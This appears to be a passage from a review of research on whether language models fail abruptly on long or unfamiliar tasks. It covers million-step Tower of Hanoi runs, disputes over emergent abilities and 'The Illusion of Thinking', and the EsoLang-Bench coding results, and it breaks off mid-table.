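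In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 1,048,575 moves. They chose this puzzle because a study by Apple researchers had found that models' success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

Their system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system asks several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

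p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 99.9% and there is no voting, its chance of making about a million correct moves in a row is roughly 1 in 10^456. If it instead votes on each move until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the chance rises to 99.9%. A less accurate model needs only a slightly larger lead. At p = 99%, the chance is 34% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible.

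Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, and the system completed the puzzle without error. The method works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake at the same step. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. The system also discarded badly formatted answers and answers of more than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 at that length. A few steps were still hard to settle, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

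This result rules out a fundamental limit on long execution for a language model inside a suitable harness. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could write out the million moves by itself. People supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important problem can be divided into such easy steps.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the wrong votes agree, and an answer wins once it leads by k votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10.

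In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping. As in the million-step experiment, they provided the strategy and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but from N = 12 it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It usually picked a legal, sensible move but then copied the board incorrectly, leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece instead, and different models had trouble with different steps.

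Their remedy, LEAD, uses the surrounding steps to check a move. It prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if it is the same every time. If the answers differ, LEAD has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before, discards continuations that contradict the moves already made, and takes a vote among the rest. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

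| Method | N = 11 | N = 12 | N = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Both rows without lookahead end in a cliff. LEAD removes it over this range because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at N = 15 right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

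GPT-5.2's results with simple voting show that length had little to do with these failures. The model solved 20% of runs at N = 13, 100% at N = 14, none at N = 15, 96% at N = 16 and none at N = 17. A formula in which success declines steadily with length cannot produce this sequence. A test of only two adjacent lengths could have shown either a cliff (N = 14 and N = 15) or a sharp improvement (N = 15 and N = 16).

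At N = 13, LEAD with o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. For GPT-5.2 at N = 17, Pushkin and Abbé also had to increase the number of initial votes to 70, because with the usual setting the answers often agreed on a mistake. They ran both OpenAI models at low reasoning effort, so higher effort might have removed some of the hard steps without LEAD or voting.

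### Strict grading and the dispute over emergent abilities

When one model is tested across a benchmark's tiers, n increases. The formula s^n can also produce a sudden change when s increases, as it does when researchers compare small and large models on the same task.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many of these jumps result from how answers are graded. If an answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, the chance of an exact match is about p^L, which stays near zero until p is fairly high. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls steadily as p rises.

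Three-digit addition is a good example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures: 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a large improvement, but it is more gradual, and the last model is more than 13 times the size of the second.

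Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, performance improved gradually rather than in jumps. When they kept exact matching but used many more test problems, the small models scored above chance, whereas earlier tests had been too small to register any success. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks with 39 preferred metrics, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

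The replies have narrowed this conclusion considerably. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also describe a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which jumps on two knowledge tests persisted under continuous metrics. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, a threshold that no choice of metric can remove.

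Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all emergent abilities were illusions, and their explanation works best for answers with many parts. For difficulty cliffs, it means that a model scoring zero under strict grading may still be giving answers that are almost right, and it is worth counting those before concluding that the model has reached a limit. Strict grading may still be appropriate, because a program with one wrong line is often useless to the person who asked for it, even if models have been improving gradually.

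### What accumulation cannot explain

Some failures come too early for small errors to have added up. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers (60 million and 124 million parameters) on four puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. Both models scored 0% at every size of River Crossing, where a group must cross a river under safety rules. Solutions in the training range average about 3.5 moves, so even a model that got each move right half the time would be expected to solve roughly one puzzle in eleven.

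On the Tower of Hanoi, the better model solved the one-disk puzzle, which takes a single move, but failed every puzzle with two or more disks. Mannem and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding errors, but the two-disk puzzle takes only three moves, so errors have little chance to compound. Their other explanation, that the models never learned the recursive structure of the solution, is more plausible, although the test set had only nine Hanoi puzzles.

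In their one success, Block World, the score also fell further than accumulated errors would explain. The player in Block World rearranges stacks of blocks. The 60-million-parameter model solved 97% of new puzzles of the sizes it had trained on and 81% of larger ones. The larger puzzles have solutions about one and a half times as long, which would have lowered the score only to about 96% if the error rate per move had stayed constant. The model must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

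A model can also fail because it lacks an idea the problem requires. Sinha and colleagues, Meyerson and colleagues, and Pushkin and Abbé all gave models the method, so their results concern only how reliably a model carries it out. If a contest problem depends on an unusual observation, a model that fails to make it may carry out a wrong plan perfectly. More careful execution will not help, and voting may only produce agreement on the wrong plan.

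Two checks can separate these cases. One is to supply the plan and see whether the score in the harder tier rises. If it does, the model was missing the plan. The other is to record where each failed attempt first goes wrong. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, first errors would be scattered along the solution and would come at step 100 on average. If they cluster at one particular step after the first, the model has a hard step of the kind that Pushkin and Abbé found. If they cluster at the first step, the failure is unrelated to the length of the solution.

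## Puzzles of growing size and the dispute over reasoning collapse

In June 2025, Apple researchers ran both of these checks on puzzles, supplying a solving method for two of the puzzles and recording where failed attempts first went wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size, and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied the same month that the test was faulty, and they were right about some of the zero scores.

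### The experiment

The Apple team turned to puzzles because scores on mathematics contests were hard to interpret. On AIME, an American school contest, models did worse in 2025 than in 2024, although people did better. The models may have seen the older problems in training. Researchers can enlarge a puzzle without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Shortest solution |
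|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checkers Jumping | Pieces of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Pairs of an actor and an agent | Roughly proportional to N; 11 crossings for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Blocks to restack | Roughly proportional to N |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for N = 2 and 3, and three people for larger N.

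The main comparison was between reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and similar models that do not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was compared with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek R1 was compared with V3. The team also tested o3-mini, at two levels of effort, and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and could not run code. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position.

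### Where the models failed

On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead. On large ones both kinds scored zero, even when the team let them spend the same total number of tokens on repeated attempts. (Twenty-five failures are weak evidence on their own, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail 25 times in a row 7% of the time. But that is unlikely to happen to several models at every larger size.)

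On the Tower of Hanoi, success rates began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 still solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles but none with nine. Checkers Jumping collapsed at N = 4, which takes 24 moves, and River Crossing mostly at N = 3. In Blocks World, both kinds of model had collapsed by 30 blocks. Solution length cannot explain the differences between puzzles, because models that failed an 11-move River Crossing solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves.

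In the Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require, and around move 100 of the 1,023 that ten disks require. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. A first mistake around move 40 or 50 implies an error rate of at least 2% per move, and at that rate only about half of the five-disk attempts would have been correct, but the model solved nearly all of them.

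### From collapse to a limit on reasoning

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models produced longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter again, mostly well below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as one sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with extra computation. However, the drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would also fit behaviour learned in training.

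The team's other main evidence is that the models collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. Following a method should take less computation than finding one, so the team concluded that the models could not carry out logical steps reliably.

For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence. The prompt gave the standard recursive algorithm, which takes only careful bookkeeping to follow. But the algorithm for Checkers Jumping was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Apple team cites this puzzle to answer the objection that models already knew the Hanoi algorithm and gained nothing from seeing it again. The answer is weak, because instructions for brute-force search don't help much either. When Pushkin and Abbé supplied the optimal strategy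 instead and asked for one move per call, o4-mini could solve puzzles far larger than N = 4.

Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that models do badly on River Crossing because examples with more pairs are rare on the web. If so, the failure is a capability gap that more practice could close.

### Did the models run out of room?

Each extra disk doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so at some size the answer no longer fits in 64,000 tokens. Lawsen (2025) estimated 10 tokens per move in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimated eight in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

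| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 4,088 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |

By both estimates, the list fits for 12 disks but not for 13. Khan and colleagues write that this limit corresponds to the reported failures, but the models collapsed at least four disks earlier, where the list takes up at most 8% of the budget. The prompt asked for a complete list of moves for every solution the model considered in its chain of thought, but 64,000 tokens have room for 25 such lists at eight disks.

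An earlier published version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that a model writes out the whole list again after every move. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and in the corrected version Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models cut their answers short, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Cutting answers short may well explain some failures on very large puzzles, but it does not explain those at eight and ten disks, because a list that merely stops early contains no illegal moves.

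Shojaee and colleagues removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by having R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

Su, Marques and colleagues (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, 2025) independently re-ran the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks. Success still collapsed, even though their 30,000-token limit cut off none of the answers. They ran each test only once, but their result and the Apple team's record of first mistakes are together enough to reject the output limit as the cause of the cliff at seven to nine disks.

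### River crossings with no solution

The objection to River Crossing was more serious. A boat that holds four or more people can get any number of pairs across. With a smaller boat that holds k people, N pairs can cross only if N ≤ 2k − 1, so the limit is three pairs with a boat for two and five pairs with a boat for three. The Apple team used a boat for three for every N above 3, so the puzzles with four and five pairs were solvable but those with six or more were impossible. As Lawsen pointed out, the models could only score zero on the impossible ones.

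Lawsen adds that the models lost points for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution. This is doubtful as a general description, because Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible. A model that calls an unsolvable puzzle impossible may therefore not have recognised that it has no solution, and its answer is only weak evidence that it did.

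The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its appendix explains that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, but does not mention that the removed puzzles had no solution. It also argues that the main finding still holds after the correction, because most of the models already collapsed at three pairs.

That is true of the models in the study, but a different model did much better. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each and without tools. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size the Apple team used for two and three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four and five pairs in a boat for three.

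With 100 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only that it could find a simple pattern and follow it accurately for 197 crossings. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, which takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs. Actors always stay with their agents, so no move can break the safety rule. The puzzles with four and five pairs are harder because they have few valid solutions and require planning. Difficulty tiers based on N alone would therefore have put the hardest puzzles near the bottom.

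Lawsen found a smaller fault in Blocks World. The prompt required the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest solution.

### Running a program instead of listing the moves

Khan and colleagues, of the drug company Pfizer, object most strongly to the ban on running code. A person who had to move ten disks on paper would probably write a short program, but the test forced the models to write out every move. They think the models failed at carrying out the steps in a restrictive interface, and the Apple team's result with the supplied algorithm supports this.

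They gave o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, access to Python. Both solved River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs and a boat for three, usually with a program that searched systematically through the possible positions. Without tools, o4-mini had failed with five pairs. A puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four was too large for a simple exhaustive search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and submitted an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it ran a simulation, found the error, switched to moving people in pairs, and solved the puzzle.

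So tools helped most when the model used them to test its own plan. But the evidence is a case study of a few conversations. The largest puzzle is also poor evidence that tools were necessary, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved much larger puzzles of the same kind without them.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model can write it from memory.

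Shojaee and colleagues make much the same point in their reply. They argue that known programs solve all four puzzles, so tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure, much as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. That is a fair defence of the test, but it also narrows the conclusion to what models can do without tools. The results still show that models fail to follow the Hanoi algorithm unaided, but they don't show a limit on what language models can solve with ordinary tools.

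### Solving the puzzle in pieces

If long answers cause the failures, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and already struggled at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

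A single model used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard, as Shojaee and colleagues had also found, but two models in dialogue kept using many tokens on the puzzles they failed. The drop in token use therefore depends on how the researcher sets up the task, which makes a built-in ceiling on reasoning less likely.

Su and colleagues let the models move one disk at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the whole solution. At eight disks, the models often returned to an earlier position and then repeated what they had done there before. Su and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent reasoning consists largely of replaying likely sequences.

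Yet Meyerson and colleagues also asked for one move at a time in their error-free run of a million moves. Their prompts included the strategy and showed only the previous move, and they chose each move by vote. Su and colleagues showed the model its full history, including its earlier mistakes, and the Apple prompts that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues adapted give the rules but no strategy. Dividing up the work is evidently not enough when the model has to work out at each stage which disk to move next.

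### Nine puzzles in 2026

The most detailed defence of a complexity limit since then comes from Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models (GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on nine kinds of puzzle, each with a finite number of positions and exact rules, at five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked each answer, and the models could not use tools.

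The table leaves out one of the nine, cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Average success on it was moderate to high.

| Puzzle | Results by level |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solve levels 1–2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 hold up at level 4 |
| Water jugs (measuring out an exact volume) | All solve levels 1–3; only Gemini 3 Pro solves level 4; none solves level 5 |
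| Boolean satisfiability (making a set of logical conditions true) | All solve levels 1–2; GPT-5 Pro solves every level up to 6 |
| Checkers Jumping | Several models collapse at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasts longest |
| Graph colouring | Strong results on levels 1–3; only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stay accurate into the middle levels |
| River Crossing | Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remain stable; the others often collapse from level 2 |
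| Rubik's Cube | All solve levels 1–3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solves level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solve level 1; none succeeds above it |

Overall, GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average success fell most between levels 3 and 4.

Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the difficulty λ at which accuracy falls fastest:

λ* = arg max |dAcc(λ)/dλ|

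This cannot show that a collapse took place, because a smooth curve also has a steepest point. A logistic curve, for example, is steepest where the chance of success is 50%, even though it declines smoothly throughout. The study also codes each result as a pass, a failure or a collapse (no complete, readable answer). If each code comes from a single attempt, as the coding suggests, a model can only jump from success to failure between one level and the next, so even a gradual decline in its chance of success would look abrupt.

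The study's central hypothesis is that true algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, and that sudden failure indicates shallow pattern matching. But its discussion of the Tower of Hanoi uses the accumulation formula, which predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, even one that follows the correct algorithm.

The levels are also hard to compare across puzzles. Utsho and colleagues intend them to represent similar increases in difficulty, but most models fail the easiest Sudoku and all solve the third level of Rubik's Cube. The checker for Checkers Jumping accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so the true scores on that puzzle may be even lower.

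The study shows that the strong models of early 2026 still failed on larger puzzles when they had no tools, and that the point of failure depends heavily on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, often collapsed early, while GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro went much further on most puzzles. No model was best on every puzzle, and GPT-5 Pro, the strongest overall, collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at a level that DeepSeek V3.2 could handle. A common ceiling on reasoning would be unlikely to produce such different rankings, so differences in training are a more natural explanation. Utsho and colleagues say that other prompts, or tools, might shift the thresholds.

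### What the corrected evidence supports

The Apple study still shows a real cliff for early-2025 models after the impossible puzzles and overlong answers are removed. In later experiments, models have solved three of the four puzzles at sizes beyond that cliff.

| Puzzle | Collapse in early 2025 | Later success | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7–9 disks | 20 disks, by GPT-4.1 mini | Strategy supplied, one move per call, voting |
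| Checkers Jumping | N = 4 | N = 13 in 76% of runs, by o4-mini | Strategy supplied, one move per call, lookahead |
| River Crossing | N = 3 | Boats for two, and up to 100 pairs with a boat for four, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | A different model |
| Blocks World | By 30 blocks | These re-runs left it out | |

The River Crossing result is the most direct evidence against a fundamental limit at that boundary, because the model had no tools or supplied strategy. The successes on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping needed both tools and a supplied strategy.

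There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a model writing out a long Hanoi solution by itself becomes unreliable at some length, even if it has learned the method. That length varies by model. In the test by Raju and Netrapalli, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate for more than three times as many moves as DeepSeek R1, which amounts to fewer than two extra disks. Puzzle scores cannot establish whether some length is out of reach for every model of this kind, because that question requires theorems about what transformers can compute.

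The newest models in these puzzle studies are GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so the studies do not show where the cliff lies for the stronger models that lead in late 2026. Scores still drop sharply with length in some recent tests. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, a model called Flash fell from 96% to 6% on one family of tasks when the investigation became longer without any stage becoming harder. The longer version also pushed older records out of the model's view, and losing them may have caused much of the drop.

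## Unfamiliar programming languages, without and with tools

EsoLang-Bench sets simple problems in unfamiliar programming languages, whereas the puzzle studies kept the rules simple and made the solutions longer. Sharma and Chopra released it in March 2026 and revised their paper in May. No model solved anything above the easy tier. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that an agent had solved 319 of 320 problems in four of the five languages.

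### Eighty exercises in five languages

The 80 problems are exercises that an introductory programming course might set. Before testing any model, Sharma and Chopra sorted them into tiers by how complex a Python solution would be.

| Tier (20 problems each) | Typical Python solution | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One loop, or only input and output | Add two whole numbers; reverse a string |
| Medium | Several loops or simple recursion | Factorial; Fibonacci numbers |
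| Hard | Nested data or more difficult text handling | Balanced parentheses; counting primes |
| Extra hard | A classical algorithm | Longest increasing subsequence |

Each problem has six tests, and grading is all-or-nothing.

Esoteric languages are ones that people invent as challenges or jokes. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program looks like a play, and the characters' lines do the calculating. The fifth language, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. This complete Brainfuck program copies its input to its output:

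`,[.,]`

The comma reads a character into the current cell. The brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell holds zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

Adding two numbers is much harder. Sharma and Chopra print this first attempt by a model:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The program reads the first character into one cell and the second into the next. The loop then adds one to the first cell and subtracts one from the second until the second reaches zero, and the program prints the first cell. This adds the characters' codes instead of the numbers in the input. For the input "5 7", the first two characters are the digit 5 (code 53) and a space (code 32), so the program prints the character with code 85, which is the letter U. The paper lists a different output, which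 this program can't produce. A correct program has to skip the space, convert characters to numbers and back, and handle minus signs. It also has to handle sums such as 999 + 1, which don't fit in a cell.

### Scores without a workspace

The model received documentation for the language, including some example code, with every problem. Sharma and Chopra tried five kinds of prompt. The simplest was a direct request for a program, and another added three solved examples. For the other three, they ran the model's program on the six tests and sent back the results and any error messages, for up to five rounds of corrections. Two of these also used extra model calls to plan or criticise the program.

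The top models solved 100% of the problems in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the best results in the esoteric languages, for any model with any of the five prompts and for two coding agents.

| Language | Best prompted model, out of 80 | Best agent, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 7 |
| Brainfuck | 5 | 11 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | not tested |
| Unlambda | 1 | not tested |
| Whitespace | 0 | not tested |

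The best prompted score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.2 achieved on Befunge-98 with direct feedback from the interpreter (the software that runs the program). The agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, could run the interpreter themselves.

Even when Sharma and Chopra sampled eight programs per problem, no model solved any problem in three of the five languages.

Worked examples hardly helped either. The paper reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Its results table implies a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 successes in 2,000 cases without examples to 31 with them. GPT-5.2 solved seven Befunge-98 problems instead of two, which equals the whole net gain. Sharma and Chopra infer that examples activate what a model already knows and don't teach it a new language, but three short programs are a weak test of that idea.

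Another possible cause of failure is the cap of 32,000 tokens on each response. A Brainfuck program for a simple sum can run to thousands of characters, so a model that reasons at length first could reach the cap before finishing the program. Sharma and Chopra do not report how many responses reached the cap, but they promise to release the raw responses, which would let anyone count.

### A boundary inside the easy tier

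Codex's results on Brainfuck suggest that the cliff lies between processing text and reading or printing decimal numbers. Sharma and Chopra describe it as a boundary between simple one-loop patterns and multi-step algorithmic reasoning. Codex solved 11 of the 20 easy problems, mostly ones that process text character by character, such as reversing a string. Eight of the nine it failed require reading or printing decimal numbers. In Python those tasks take one short command, so tiers based on Python solutions put both kinds of problem at the same level.

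Sharma and Chopra explain that fewer than 0.1% of the Brainfuck programs online contain routines for decimal numbers. They write that if a pattern is missing from the training data, "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles".

This doesn't explain all the zeros above the easy tier. Several medium problems involve no numbers at all. One asks for the characters of a string at even positions. If positions count from zero, this program should do it:

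`,[.,,]`

This program is one character longer than the program that copies its input. An agent that could convert a string to capitals in Brainfuck should be able to write it, so a score of zero across the whole medium tier is puzzling. Neither a lack of training data nor the depth of reasoning explains that score.

### Rare languages and invalid programs

Python appears in more than 10 million public repositories on GitHub. The esoteric languages appear in 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer. AI companies also have little reason to train models on them, because nobody uses them commercially. Sharma and Chopra therefore attribute the low scores to a lack of training data.

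They cite the kinds of errors as support. A compile error means the interpreter rejects a program before running it, and a logic error means the program runs but prints the wrong output. In Brainfuck, the most common of the five languages, 12–20% of errors were compile errors and 55–65% were logic errors. In Unlambda, 88–95% were compile errors, and in Whitespace all of them were. On this account, models have learned to write valid Brainfuck but not programs that produce the right output, and in the rarest languages they can't write valid code at all.

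Some of this shift comes from the languages' grammars. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, and a program is invalid only if its brackets don't match, so almost any text is a valid program. A low rate of compile errors is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the language. The figures for the other languages are also uncertain. The paper attributes 35–60% of Befunge-98 errors to logic, whereas Sharma and Chopra's project page attributes 93.4% to runtime failures, such as endless loops.

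Rarity predicts the scores poorly too. Models did better on Befunge-98 than on Brainfuck, although Brainfuck is more common. Sharma and colleagues counted files in a large collection of public code and found Befunge-98 and Whitespace about equally rare, each with roughly one file for every million in Python. Shakespeare was about ten times rarer, yet models solved a few problems in it and none in Whitespace.

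Whitespace seems to be a special case. In March, Sharma and Chopra suspected that the models' tokenisers were dropping or merging the spaces. In May, they reported that the tokenisers preserved known programs exactly, but that the models added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. They say that their interpreter rejects visible characters, although the language is supposed to ignore them. This mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because an interpreter that ignored visible characters would still treat the spaces in an English sentence as commands.

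The worked examples that Sharma and Chopra list for Whitespace are solutions to three of the benchmark's own problems, including the sum of two integers. A model that copied those programs should have solved all three, but every model scored zero. (The March version says that the examples revealed no solutions to test problems, which appears to conflict with the list.) If the list is right, the models could not even reproduce a correct Whitespace program from the prompt. In that case, their difficulty had more to do with writing invisible characters than with understanding the language.

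### Are the languages simply harder?

In an appendix to the May version, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone does not produce scores near zero across a whole benchmark. They are responding to the possible objection that models would fail in these languages even with plenty of training data. They point out that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, found new mathematical results and written good code in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. They also cite a test on mathematical functions in which a model's score fell gradually, from about 1.0 to 0.2, as the functions became more deeply nested.

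None of this evidence comes from giving models the same problem in languages of differing rarity. An olympiad medal shows that a system can solve difficult problems in familiar notation. Rust is less common than Python, but it has named variables and built-in arithmetic, while Brainfuck has neither. Addition in Brainfuck would be long-winded however many Brainfuck programs a model had been trained on.

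One author wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using the same documentation and testing them in the interpreter, so those problems can be solved with that information. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that this is not a human baseline. They mention no limit on how often the author could test a program, whereas the models had at most five rounds of corrections.

One solution printed in the first study is a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72." The follow-up's guide to Shakespeare gives that exact line as an example of invalid code. The interpreter or its documentation may have changed between the two studies, which would make the Shakespeare scores hard to compare.

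### How the claim changed between versions

In March, Sharma and Chopra wrote that the zeros suggested "fundamental limitations rather than incremental capability gaps". On the project page, they called the result "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities". In one abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they wrote that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". In another, they applied "fundamental limitations" more narrowly, to how models learn from examples in a prompt.

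The May version is considerably more cautious, which is sensible given the evidence. Sharma and Chopra now describe the results as "capability gaps" and say only that the pattern is consistent with scarce training data. They add that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example one that varies the amount of training on an invented mini-language.

The May version also lists GPT-5.4 xhigh (GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in place of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and it gives a lower randomness setting. But the best score is still 11.2%, and the significance values, 0.505 and 0.803, are the same to three decimal places. New runs with different models would be very unlikely to reproduce those values, so it is unclear which models produced them. This affects any comparison with the follow-up, which used GPT-5.4 xhigh. If the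 earlier scores came from GPT-5.2, both the model and the test conditions changed between the studies.

### Six agents with a workspace

Sharma and colleagues gave six coding agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the problems in order and couldn't return to earlier ones. It had a persistent workspace where it could edit files, keep code from earlier problems and run programs as often as it liked. It could submit up to three programs per problem to the six hidden tests, and after each submission it learned only how many tests the program had passed.

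The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80, with the average percentage over the four languages.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
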